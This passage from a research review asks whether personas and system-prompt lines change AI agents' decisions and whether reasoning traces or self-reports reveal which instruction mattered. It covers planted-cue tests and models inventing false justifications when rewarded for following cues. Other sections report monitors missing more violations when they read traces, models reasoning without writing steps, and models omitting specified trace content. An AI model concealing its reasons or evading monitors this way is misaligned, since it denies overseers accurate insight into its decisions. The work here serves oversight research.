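At each decision point, the researchers repeated the call without the persona. They kept the character's name, location and factual memories, and all earlier events in the story. They removed its goals and its views of the other characters, and replaced its traits with the sentence "You are a character in this story." The resulting action is the model default for that situation.

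The judge gave every action one of five labels, according to how hard the character pushed. From weakest to strongest, they are yield, hold (wait or avoid acting), press (pursue a goal by ordinary means), oppose, and cross (cross a line, for example through force, threats, theft or deception). The judge also predicted a label for each character from the persona and the situation, without seeing the action. It could add one neighbouring label if the persona clearly supported it. The predicted labels form the persona's range.

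If y is the label of the character's action, y⁰ the label of the action without the persona, and I the persona's range, the two main measures are

adherence = P(y is in I)

efficacy = P(y is in I, and y⁰ ≠ y)

Adherence is the share of decisions that fit the persona. Efficacy is the share that fit the persona and came out differently without it. Together they sort every decision into one of four cells, shown here with the shares for GPT-5.5:

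| | Action fits the persona | Action doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Same label without the persona | adhere-but-empty: 69% | overridden: 6% |
| Different label without the persona | adhere-and-effective: 17% | neither: 8% |

In one story, removing the persona changed a character's decision. Two restorers, Caspar and Nell, have finished a job in Lady Isolde Varne's manor and want to be paid and leave, but she orders them into separate rooms. Caspar's persona puts solidarity above comfort, and he openly refuses to leave Nell. Without the persona, GPT-5.5 had Caspar walk towards his assigned room while looking for exits.

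Zhang and colleagues also interviewed the characters at five points in each replay to check that their personas were still recognisable. They excluded characters that failed this test, which left 2,824 decisions:

| Model | Adherence | Efficacy | Default fits the persona | Adherence minus default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
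| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

The models chose an action that fit the persona in more than four decisions in five when they were given the persona, as the first column shows, and in about three in four without it. The first column alone therefore overstates how many decisions the personas controlled.

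The default fell outside the persona's range in the remaining quarter of decisions. In these cases, the character followed the persona 54% to 68% of the time with five of the models, and 36% of the time with Gemini. The default was weaker than the expected label in about one decision in six, and stronger in about one in ten.

Isolde's persona places her supremacy above any moral restraint. When Claude Sonnet 5 played her, she affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 out of 100 for her traits. But at one decision where the judge expected a forceful action, she chose a more cautious one, and the model without her persona backed down in the same way. Across all characters, the correlation between trait scores and efficacy was weak, ranging from −0.22 to +0.09 depending on the model. A character's answers about who it is are therefore very weak evidence of whether its persona changes what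 it does.

### Chance, the judge and the shared prompt

Zhang and colleagues sampled each action without the persona only once, at temperature 0.7, so some labels would have changed even if the persona had stayed in the prompt. If a persona has no effect and the model picks the expected label 80% of the time, the chance of getting that label with the persona but not without it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. This equals the efficacy they measured for Claude, Kimi and Qwen.

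In an appendix, they prove that efficacy is a lower bound on the share of decisions that the persona changed. But the proof assumes that a rerun gives the same label whenever the persona made no difference. They acknowledge that sampling noise can break this assumption, but argue that sorting actions into broad labels absorbs the noise. They could have tested this by rerunning each decision with the persona still in place, but they report no such test. It would have taken 3,846 more calls, compared with about 111,000 for the replays.

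The published figures allow a partial check. If the personas had no effect, chance would move decisions out of the persona's range as often as into it, so adherence would equal the rate at which default decisions fit the persona. Adherence is higher than that for all six models, by 2 points for Gemini and by 8 to 12 points for the other five. These differences, shown in the last column of the table, measure the persona's average influence on whether an action fits it. They are a better estimate than efficacy because random changes in the two directions cancel out.

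Even these differences may be slightly too large. The judge chose the decision points by reading what the characters did when they had their personas, and skipped waiting and routine behaviour. Sampling again at the same points would therefore produce routine behaviour more often, even with the same persona.

The shared history has the opposite effect. The model without the persona still read a story that the persona had already influenced, so it may have continued in character. Zhang and colleagues therefore give adherence as the upper bound on the share of decisions that the persona changed, including through the history. For GPT-5.5, the resulting range of 17% to 86% is too wide to be very useful. The upper bound also assumes that a persona never makes the model act out of character. About 5% of GPT-5.5's decisions fit the persona only when it was absent, which could be chance or a counterexample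 to that assumption.

To measure the effect of personas over a whole story, the researchers had GPT-5.5 play all 40 stories without them. On seven-point scales, these replays were about half a point less eventful than those with personas and ended about half a point further from resolving their central conflict. The mood of the stories and the warmth between characters did not measurably change. This suggests that personas have a modest total effect on the plot, at least for GPT-5.5, but doesn't show how many decisions they changed.

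All the labels came from one judge model. Three researchers checked it, but they agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.51 for the characters' actions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge agreed better with their majority view, at 0.71. On a sample of 150 decisions that over-represented disagreements between persona and default, efficacy was 0.25 by the judge's labels and 0.18 by the human ones. Labelling errors probably make efficacy look higher than it is, which strengthens the finding that the personas changed few decisions.

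The finding that models are cautious by default is less certain. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. But every character's prompt, with or without a persona, included the instruction "Never add drama for its own sake" and described hesitating and waiting as acceptable. The caution may therefore come partly from these instructions. Removing a persona still leaves the model responding to the rest of the prompt, which is rarely neutral.

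A persona is also hard to separate from the facts about a character. For example, the memories of a girl named Sela include wanting to understand the source of some magic "more than anything", which is as much a goal as a memory. Zhang and colleagues tried only one way of separating the two.

### Thirteen agents on a social network

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, compared personas with other parts of an agent's setup. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a site like Reddit where AI agents post and comment. The control agent used OpenClaw's default files and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents had a different persona file (SOUL.md), four ran on a different model, and four had different operating rules (AGENTS.md), which determined how freely they could act and whether they kept a memory. The table shows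 the lowest and highest average in each group:

| What varied | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona file | 9 to 261 | 0 to 23 | 3 to 33 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 0 to 3 | 14 to 20 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules | 66 to 93 | 5 to 19 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 11 |
| Control agent | 92 | 8 | 11 | 8 |

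The persona file had the largest effect on length and style, but the number of communities varied most among the agents with different operating rules. In their abstract, Wilson and colleagues call the persona the dominant lever, but their more detailed conclusion is that no part of the setup matters most for every outcome.

The large effect on style is unsurprising, because the persona files give direct instructions about style as well as describing a character. Oracle, which averaged nine words, had a file with the lines "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and "Never ask questions". Explainer, which averaged 261 words, had a file with an instruction to unpack every idea fully.

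Oracle asked no questions, as its persona file required. The agent that ran on GPT-5.4 also asked none, although it had the default persona file, which doesn't forbid questions. If Oracle had run on GPT-5.4, its lack of questions would have looked like obedience to the persona, even though the model might have asked none without that instruction.

The study ran only one agent per setup, so some of the differences may be due to chance. One agent, Ghost, had rules that favoured short replies and discouraged joining new communities. Yet it wrote the longest posts of the four agents with modified rules and visited eleven communities, more than any other agent in the study. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost formed no habits because it had no memory. That is possible, but another agent with the same setup might have visited far fewer communities.

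The prompts that started each session also differed. The control agent and the agents with new personas were told to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while the agents on other models were told only to engage with the platform. Any difference between those agents and the control could therefore come from the model or the prompt. Every agent had some persona file, so the study compared personas with one another but did not test an agent without one.

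### Removing a persona with no visible effect

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left AI coding agents on a simulated island for thirty hours with twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and no task. Thirteen agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 with a persona file, SOUL.md, that described them as naturally curious and easily bored. They built towers, laid out pictures of constellations and invented a form of bowling. Five more agents ran without this file and with a much shorter system prompt. The researchers saw no clear difference between the two groups in the range of activities.

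Changing the model had a much more obvious effect. Five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 kept the full persona but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported laying out a pattern on the ground. Changing the model also meant changing the coding software around it, so the difference may not be due to the model alone.

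Opus 4.7 probably explores by default when it has an island and nothing to do, so telling it to be curious adds little. But five agents are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers also sorted the activities using a fixed list of categories, which can't reveal differences within a category. The persona may well have affected things they didn't count. For instance, it allowed swearing, and one agent wrote "HOLY SHIT" when it seemed to have succeeded at juggling.

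### Adding a role to a request

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected real requests in which users had given a chatbot a persona, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and wrote a matching version of each without the persona. Both versions contained the same constraints, such as "respond in exactly 8 sentences", which a program could check.

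Adding the role made all eight models worse at following these constraints. The share of responses that passed the strict check fell by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least affected model, and by 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, the most affected. Differences in response length explained almost none of the drop.

The role also made most models' answers more expert, according to a judge model. The score for expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points for four Qwen models and by 8 points for GPT-5.4, but did not rise for Claude. Judge models from three other companies agreed that expert depth improved overall. In one example, adding "as a data scientist" to a request about sepsis led a model to warn that the usual treatment with fluids can be dangerous for patients with brain injuries.

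A persona can have a large effect on behaviour unrelated to its wording. For example, the phrase "as a data scientist" can lead a model to ignore a limit of eight sentences, though the phrase contains no instruction about length. An investigator who looked only for decisions that match the persona would miss this effect.

The conversations ran for three to five turns. The simulated user saw different replies in the two versions, so only the first turn isolates the effect of the role.

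### Persona against memory

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, measured how much of a persona's effect remains in an agent's memory. They ran fifty agents in a closed social world, each with a fixed persona prompt and a memory it wrote itself. In one run, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then copied ordinary agents, gave each copy either the authoritarian agent's persona or memory, and tested the copies on a set of personality measures.

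Across twenty ordinary agents, either swap moved the test results about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent. Memory had a slightly larger effect than the persona. The two effects add up to 120% of the distance, so they must overlap. If the full distance is 1, the interaction term is

1 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.2

It is negative, as it was for the two refund instructions that were each enough alone. The overlap makes sense, because the authoritarian agent wrote its memories while it had that persona. Replacing only its persona prompt would leave more than half of the difference in place.

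The experiment used one authoritarian agent and one model, so the 60% figure may not hold elsewhere. It also comes from personality tests, and Isolde's interviews are a reason not to assume that such answers predict decisions. Alisch and colleagues also checked live behaviour by swapping two agents' memories and restarting the world, and each agent acted like the other from its next turn. But they swapped the conversation history too, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the memory file.

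Cloos and colleagues found a more specific effect of memory on the island. One agent had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from its notes, it built an average of two five-block towers instead of six, while its scores on three other tasks didn't change. The model needed the note or a fresh discovery to know what the rock could do, but it apparently didn't need the persona in SOUL.md to explore.

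### Why the results differ

A persona has little room to change behaviour if the model already acts as the persona would. In the story experiment, GPT-5.5's default behaviour fit the persona 74% of the time, so the persona could add at most 26 percentage points, and it added 12. Gemini's persona could add at most 19 points and added 2. Oracle's persona had far more room to change behaviour, because the control agent wrote ten times as many words as Oracle.

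The personas also differed in how directly they addressed what the researchers measured. "Never ask questions" leaves little room for interpretation, while "You are naturally curious" is compatible with almost anything an agent might do on an island. Most of the text in the story personas describes values and tendencies, so the model has to infer what they imply for each choice.

Finally, some measures detect smaller changes than others. One extra sentence can break a limit of eight sentences, and a word count changes with any change in length. The story experiment had only five labels, so a character could refuse an order in a different tone and still get the same label. A persona may therefore change nearly every sentence an agent writes but few of its decisions. For someone investigating a refusal or a deleted file, the evidence on decisions is more relevant than the evidence on style.

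### What a match with the persona can prove

The story experiment gives a rough estimate of how often a decision that fits a persona depended on it. For GPT-5.5, 86% of decisions fit the persona when it was present and 74% did when it was absent. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, between 14% and 30% of the fitting decisions would not have fit if the persona had been removed from that call and the history kept the same. For Gemini, the share is between 2% and 23%.

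Most extreme behaviour that fits a persona, such as a threat from a ruthless character, did not depend on the persona. Across all six models, when the judge expected a character to cross a line, the character did so 80% of the time with the persona and 66% of the time without it. By then, the facts of the situation and the story so far usually favoured crossing the line too. Between 18% and 43% of these transgressions depended on the persona.

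A decision that matches the persona is strong evidence of the persona's influence only if the model would rarely make that decision without it. This is probably true of Oracle's nine-word posts, since the control agent on the same model averaged 92 words. For most decisions, the only way to learn the model's default is to rerun it without the persona. If the versions with and without the persona made a given decision at rates of 80% and 66%, telling those rates apart would take about 150 runs of each version.

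## Whether written reasoning names the instruction that mattered

Someone who has a record of a refusal but can't rerun the model will probably read the reasoning trace to find out why it refused. How much they can learn depends on the trace's faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what affected the answer. A trace can be unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true. For example, Pip, the shop assistant, might refuse a refund because of the receipt rule while the trace mentions only the state of the boots.

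Because grading a trace requires knowing what affected the answer, most researchers put the influence into the prompt themselves.

### The planted-cue test

A planted cue is a piece of text that points the model towards a particular answer. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C.
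3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the one the cue suggested.
4. Read the traces from those cases and count how many acknowledge the cue.

The result is

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose trace acknowledges the cue / all changed answers

This is the same comparison as deleting a line from a system prompt, but in the other direction.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 and found that models followed cues without mentioning them, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to two models that reason at length before answering. When the cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the cues. These models often invented a justification instead of mentioning the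 cue, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

### How the rate depends on the cue and the judge

Young repeated the test with twelve open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of cue. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the cue. A second method searched the traces for telltale phrases and passed the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table shows how many traces each method counted as acknowledging the cue:

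| Cue | Changed answers | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
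| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the expert. The phrase search counted any trace that mentioned what the professor believed, while Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that belief. Nearly all the traces apparently mention the professor, but only about half use the professor's view as a reason for the answer. An investigator can face the same problem when a trace quotes the receipt rule but justifies a refusal on other grounds.

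The rates also varied between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its 39% in the 2025 test. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. A model's faithfulness rate on one test is therefore a weak predictor of its rate on another.

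Some of the changed answers may be accidents, because Young ran each question only once with each cue and once without. The sixth cue, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, gives a rough idea of how many. The model switched to that answer in only 186 of 5,976 runs. If 186 of the 650 changes in the first row were also accidents, and none of those traces acknowledged the cue, the true acknowledgment rate for that cue would be about 50%. That would still be lower than Sonnet's rate for any other cue in the table.

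The models most often acknowledged cues that involved breaking a rule. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Most lines in a system prompt are legitimate and unremarkable, so a model may be less likely to mention them. If the pattern carries over to system prompts, traces would omit ordinary instructions more often than these averages suggest.

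### The same cue in a message or a tool result

Agents also read emails, files and search results, so a cue can reach them outside the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, built a test called FACE-Eval to find out whether a cue's location affects what the trace discloses. Their cues reveal a user's preference, and they check whether the model tailors its answer to that preference.

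FACE-Eval has 100 scenarios, 20 for each of five kinds of preference. One kind is political (liberal or conservative), and another is whether the user is an expert or a novice. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers varied the cue in two ways:

- It arrived either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.
- It was either explicit, as a summary of what the user prefers, or implicit, as raw material such as emails or browsing history from which the model had to infer the preference.

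Each cue had the same wording in the user's message and in the tool result, so the two conditions differed only in the cue's location and the tool call around it. The researchers presented the explicit cue in the user's message in two formats, so each cue came in five versions rather than four, but they pooled the two formats in the results. With two sides to each preference and five types of source material, the 100 scenarios gave 5,000 samples with a cue. Another 100 samples had no cue and served as controls.

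Gema and colleagues ran 15 open-weight models, with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, three times on every sample. They counted a response only if it took a stance and the same model had not taken one in the matching run without a cue. They used a judge model to assess the trace and the answer in separate calls. In one call, the judge received the trace without the answer and assessed whether the trace contained a stated intention to tailor the response to the preference, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue. In the other, the judge received only the answer and assessed whether it followed the preference.

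These judgements give three rates. Suppose 100 responses count, 60 of them follow the preference, and 45 of those 60 have a trace that states the decision to do so:

- The cue-following rate is the share of all responses that follow the preference, here 0.60.
- The verbalized commitment rate is the share of the cue-following responses whose trace states the decision, here 45/60 or 0.75.
- The unverbalized adoption rate is the share of all responses that follow the preference without such a statement, here 0.60 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.15.

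All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, with gaps ranging from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All of them also stated it less often for implicit cues than for explicit ones. Unverbalized adoption was higher for tool results on every model, by 0.03 to 0.21, and higher for implicit cues in 28 of 30 comparisons. The two exceptions were OLMo models that rarely followed cues from tools.

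Implicit cues are harder to read, but that does not fully explain why models say less about them in their traces. The researchers had 11 of the models rate how clearly each cue revealed the preference, and at equal clarity, the verbalized commitment rate was still 0.13 to 0.14 higher for explicit cues.

It is less certain that the cue changed every answer that matched it. Every scenario came with cues for both sides, so a model that always voted the same way would match the cue half the time. Requiring the model to be uncommitted without a cue removes many such cases. But a model that hedged in one run may take a side in the next for unrelated reasons, and then there is no influence from the cue to disclose. Across all models, the cue-following rate was between 0.43 and 0.58 in the four conditions, which isn't far from what such coincidences could produce. If tool results influenced models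 less often than messages did, coincidence alone could create part of the gap.

Gema and colleagues also tested whether the traces helped another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, detect tailored answers. With the trace, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the trace to the rest of the transcript improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message, and by no detectable amount for cues from tools.

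### Asking for sources in the system prompt

If models leave out cues only because nobody asked for them, an instruction to mention them should help. Gema and colleagues told the model in the system prompt to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how each source affected the answer.

The gap in unverbalized adoption between tool results and user messages narrowed on seven models, widened on four and didn't clearly change on the other four. On the three Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B, it narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about cues in the user's message, which is not an improvement. Only GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek models became more open about tool results. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

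In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026), eleven models mentioned planted hints in 20.7% of trials under an ordinary prompt. When instructed to check for hints and report any they found, they mentioned them in 100% of trials. But under that instruction they also seemed to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. The instruction also lowered their accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made them follow the misleading hints more often.

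Mehta's figures for false reports are probably too high. The software counted a response as reporting a hint if it contained words such as "hint" or "metadata", so it would have counted "I see no hints here". The same flaw could inflate the 100% figure. Still, when a prompt requires the model to name its sources, the resulting trace is weak evidence that those sources affected its answer.

System prompts can also make traces less informative. Gema and colleagues cite an experiment by Duzan and Cooper Stickland in which developer-style prompts told the model to focus on the task and set aside background details. With these prompts, a monitor detected the cue's influence in 5% of cases, down from 16%, although the cue still affected the model's behaviour. An operator could easily write such an instruction without meaning to hide anything.

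FACE-Eval never placed a cue in the system prompt, so we can only infer what its results mean for personas. Its contrast between explicit and implicit cues seems the more relevant part. "Refuse refunds without a receipt" states what to do, while "You are careful with the shop's money" leaves the model to work out how to treat a customer with no receipt. By analogy, traces would probably disclose the second line less often. But the location of a cue also mattered, and the results don't show whether models treat a system prompt more like a user's message or a tool result. Traces might mention the system prompt often because models are trained to obey it, or rarely because it is always there.

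### How a persona can act through the trace

A persona can influence a decision without appearing in the trace in two quite different ways. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe faithfulness in terms that help to separate them. If P is the prompt, C the reasoning trace (also called the chain of thought) and A the answer, information can travel from P to A through C, or directly. They require three things of a faithful trace:

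- Sufficiency means that the trace largely settles the answer. In the notation of information theory, H(A | C), the uncertainty about A that remains once C is known, is low.
- Completeness means that the prompt tells nothing more about the answer once the trace is known. The measure is I(P; A | C), the information that P adds about A given C, and it should be close to zero.
- Necessity means that the model uses the trace, so that changing the trace changes the answer.

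Suppose Pip's prompt contains the line "You are careful with the shop's money". In one case, Pip writes the same neutral trace ("The customer has no receipt and wants a refund") with or without the line, but refuses the refund in 80% of runs with it and 20% without it. The line affects the answer without changing the trace, and the trace is incomplete because it omits that influence.

In the other case, the persona changes the trace. Pip sometimes writes a strict trace, with a sentence such as "Without proof of purchase, a refund is too risky", and sometimes a lenient one:

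| | Strict trace | Lenient trace |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with the persona | 80% | 20% |
| Share of runs without the persona | 10% | 90% |
| Refusals after this trace, with or without the persona | 95% | 10% |

Pip now refuses in 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78% of runs with the persona and in about 19% without it. The persona's influence is about 0.60, roughly the same as in the first case. But the trace is complete, because once we know which trace Pip wrote, the persona makes no further difference to the answer. The trace is also fairly sufficient, and necessary if replacing the strict trace with the lenient one would change the answer. A trace can therefore meet all three requirements without mentioning the persona that produced it.

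As with the refund agent, deleting the persona while keeping the trace fixed would reveal only the direct effect in the first case.

Jia and colleagues measure completeness for the prompt as a whole. One method stops the model from attending to the prompt while it produces the answer, and compares the answer's probabilities with the normal ones. Information that isn't written in the trace can still reach the answer, because the model had access to the prompt when it processed each token of the trace. A second method computes how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt's tokens and in the trace's tokens.

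They checked their measures on two models that had followed hints in science questions. Other models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. As expected, the sensitivity measures ranked Qwen as more faithful, but a measure of necessity based on blocking the trace ranked DeepSeek as more faithful. This is limited support for the sensitivity measures, since a random ranking of two models would be right half the time.

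### When the model needs its trace

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, defended reasoning traces in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025). It argued that the cues usually tested are too easy to use. A model can adopt a professor's answer without reasoning about it, so its failure to mention the cue is weak evidence about decisions that require substantial reasoning. When a cue takes several steps to use, the model generally has to write those steps down, where a reader can find them.

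Emmons and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument. They argued that monitoring failed in earlier cases because the model could answer without a reasoning trace, then wrote one to justify the answer it already had. If the model needs the trace to reach its answer, monitoring should work. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tests this argument.

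Bürger and colleagues used questions for which the models needed a reasoning trace, counting a trace as necessary if the chance of reaching the answer without one was below 1%. They removed one attribute from each question, such as the patient's sex from a medical case, and measured how often the model still reached the same answer. From the rates with and without the attribute, they computed R, the smallest share of the answers that the attribute must have influenced (Tian and Pearl's lower bound on the probability of necessity). Traces fail the test if they acknowledge the attribute less often than R.

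In the refund example, R is 0.78 for lines A and B together. The approving traces would fail if only 40% of them mentioned either line. For line A alone, with line B still in the prompt, R is 0.02. Bürger and colleagues would not test line A's effect because they test only effects above 8 percentage points. A trace can therefore leave out one of two duplicate instructions and still pass.

On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required the reasoning trace, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

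As an explanation, Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model may need its trace for one part of a task but not for another. For example, it might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units step by step, then take the patient's age into account in a single step. An attribute can also slightly influence many steps without being the subject of any of them. The researchers expect traces to become reliable only when an influence requires a long series of steps devoted to it, which would reconcile their results with those of Emmons and colleagues.

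METR's defence therefore applies better to some instructions than others. If a system prompt contains a formula for calculating partial refunds from the age of the shoes, the model will probably write out the calculation. An instruction like "You are careful with the shop's money" requires no calculation, and it can affect the final judgement or every step without being mentioned, even if the agent needs a long trace to work out what the customer paid.

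### Influence without a mention

Another reply is that planted-cue tests measure the wrong thing. According to Exame, Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a cue can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the usual test for not mentioning the cue counted as faithful by other measures.

This is a fair objection to calling such traces deceptive or useless. Pip's strict trace gives the real grounds for the refusal, and anyone who disagrees with the decision can dispute those grounds. But the trace doesn't show whether the persona caused the refusal, because Pip might have written the same sentence without it, as it would in one run out of ten in the example. Finding out requires comparing traces with and without the persona.

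Reading the reasoning trace can even mislead a monitor. Exame reports a security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. It missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning trace. One possible explanation is that a plausible reason for an action makes a reader less suspicious of it, and people who investigate incidents may be just as susceptible. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records compared, so the result may not be typical. In other tests, reading the traces helped monitors find problems they had missed.

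### What a mention or an omission is worth

All these tests measure how often traces cite a cue that made a difference. To use a trace as evidence about one decision, we also need to know how often traces cite an instruction that made no difference. Planted-cue tests discard those cases in the third step. Bürger and colleagues don't report that rate either, explaining that their method can't reliably identify responses that the attribute didn't influence.

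An example with invented numbers shows why both rates matter. Suppose reruns suggest a 50% chance that the receipt rule caused Pip's refusal. Suppose also that Pip cites the rule in the trace 70% of the time when the rule causes the refusal, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If Pip cites the rule in this trace, the probability that the rule caused the refusal rises to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20), or 78%. If Pip doesn't cite it, the probability falls to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.80), or 27%.

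But a model might easily cite the receipt rule in its trace whenever a customer has no receipt, because the rule is relevant. If it did so 70% of the time in both situations, reading the trace would leave the probability at 50%. The phrase search in Young's experiment suggests this is a real concern, since a model can mention a professor in nearly every trace without relying on the professor each time.

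Even with both rates, the result is only a probability. An experiment that adds and removes an attribute can't establish whether the attribute influenced one particular response, so Bürger and colleagues draw conclusions only about sets of traces.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

METR's argument depends on models needing to write out their reasoning, and by late 2026 models needed to do this less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for monitorability, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes as the extent to which monitors can catch a system. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

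One of their measures is the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing any steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the findings, states that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this does not need to write anything down to apply a rule about receipts.

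Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied the same trend across models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). They found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pre-training. The business magazine Инк reports that training methods, design choices and the wish to save computing power also contribute. A small model with a long trace can sometimes match a larger one with a short trace, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. A design change at OpenAI lets models think for longer before they produce each token of the trace, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, and this may make their traces sparser.

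Newer models are also better at following instructions about what to write in their traces. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases for traces of about a thousand tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found a similar improvement when it told models to leave out specified content, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models omit things in ordinary use. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) found that greater control over written reasoning can make it less revealing, even in models that weren't trained to hide anything.

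None of this shows that models are hiding their reasons. Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. Whether or not models hide their reasons, an omission is weaker evidence when a model writes less. Suppose a newer version of Pip mentions everything a fifth as often, so that its trace cites the receipt rule in 14% of refusals that depended on the rule and 4% of those that didn't. A mention would still raise the probability that the rule was responsible from 50% to 78%, but mentions would be rare, and an omission would lower the probability only to 47%.

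## Asking the model what it relied on

When a trace is sparse or the provider withholds it, an investigator can still ask the model what its decision depended on. The reply, called a self-attribution, is evidence separate from the trace. Unlike the trace, a self-attribution comes after the answer and can't affect it, so it is useful only if it is accurate.

### Omissions and false attributions

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models name a piece of information when, and only when, their answer depends on it. In the main test, a model gets a trivia question and a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The prompt also tells the model to end with a line containing "RELIED ON:" followed by any supplied information its answer depends on, or "none".

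The researchers then delete the suggestion, ask the question four more times and count how many of these reruns give the suggested answer anyway:

- If the model originally gave the suggested answer but at most one rerun does, the suggestion was influential.
- If the model originally gave a different answer, or at least three reruns give the suggested one, the suggestion was not influential.
- If the model gave the suggested answer and exactly two reruns do too, the case doesn't count.

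The model can fail to name a suggestion that influenced it (an omission) or claim to have relied on one that made no difference (a false attribution). Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates. A model scores 0.50 if it always names the suggestion, never names it, or guesses at random. Planted-cue tests of reasoning traces usually count only omissions.

Zhou and colleagues gave 1,708 questions to eleven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Six of the models show the pattern:

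| Model | Names influential suggestions | Names non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
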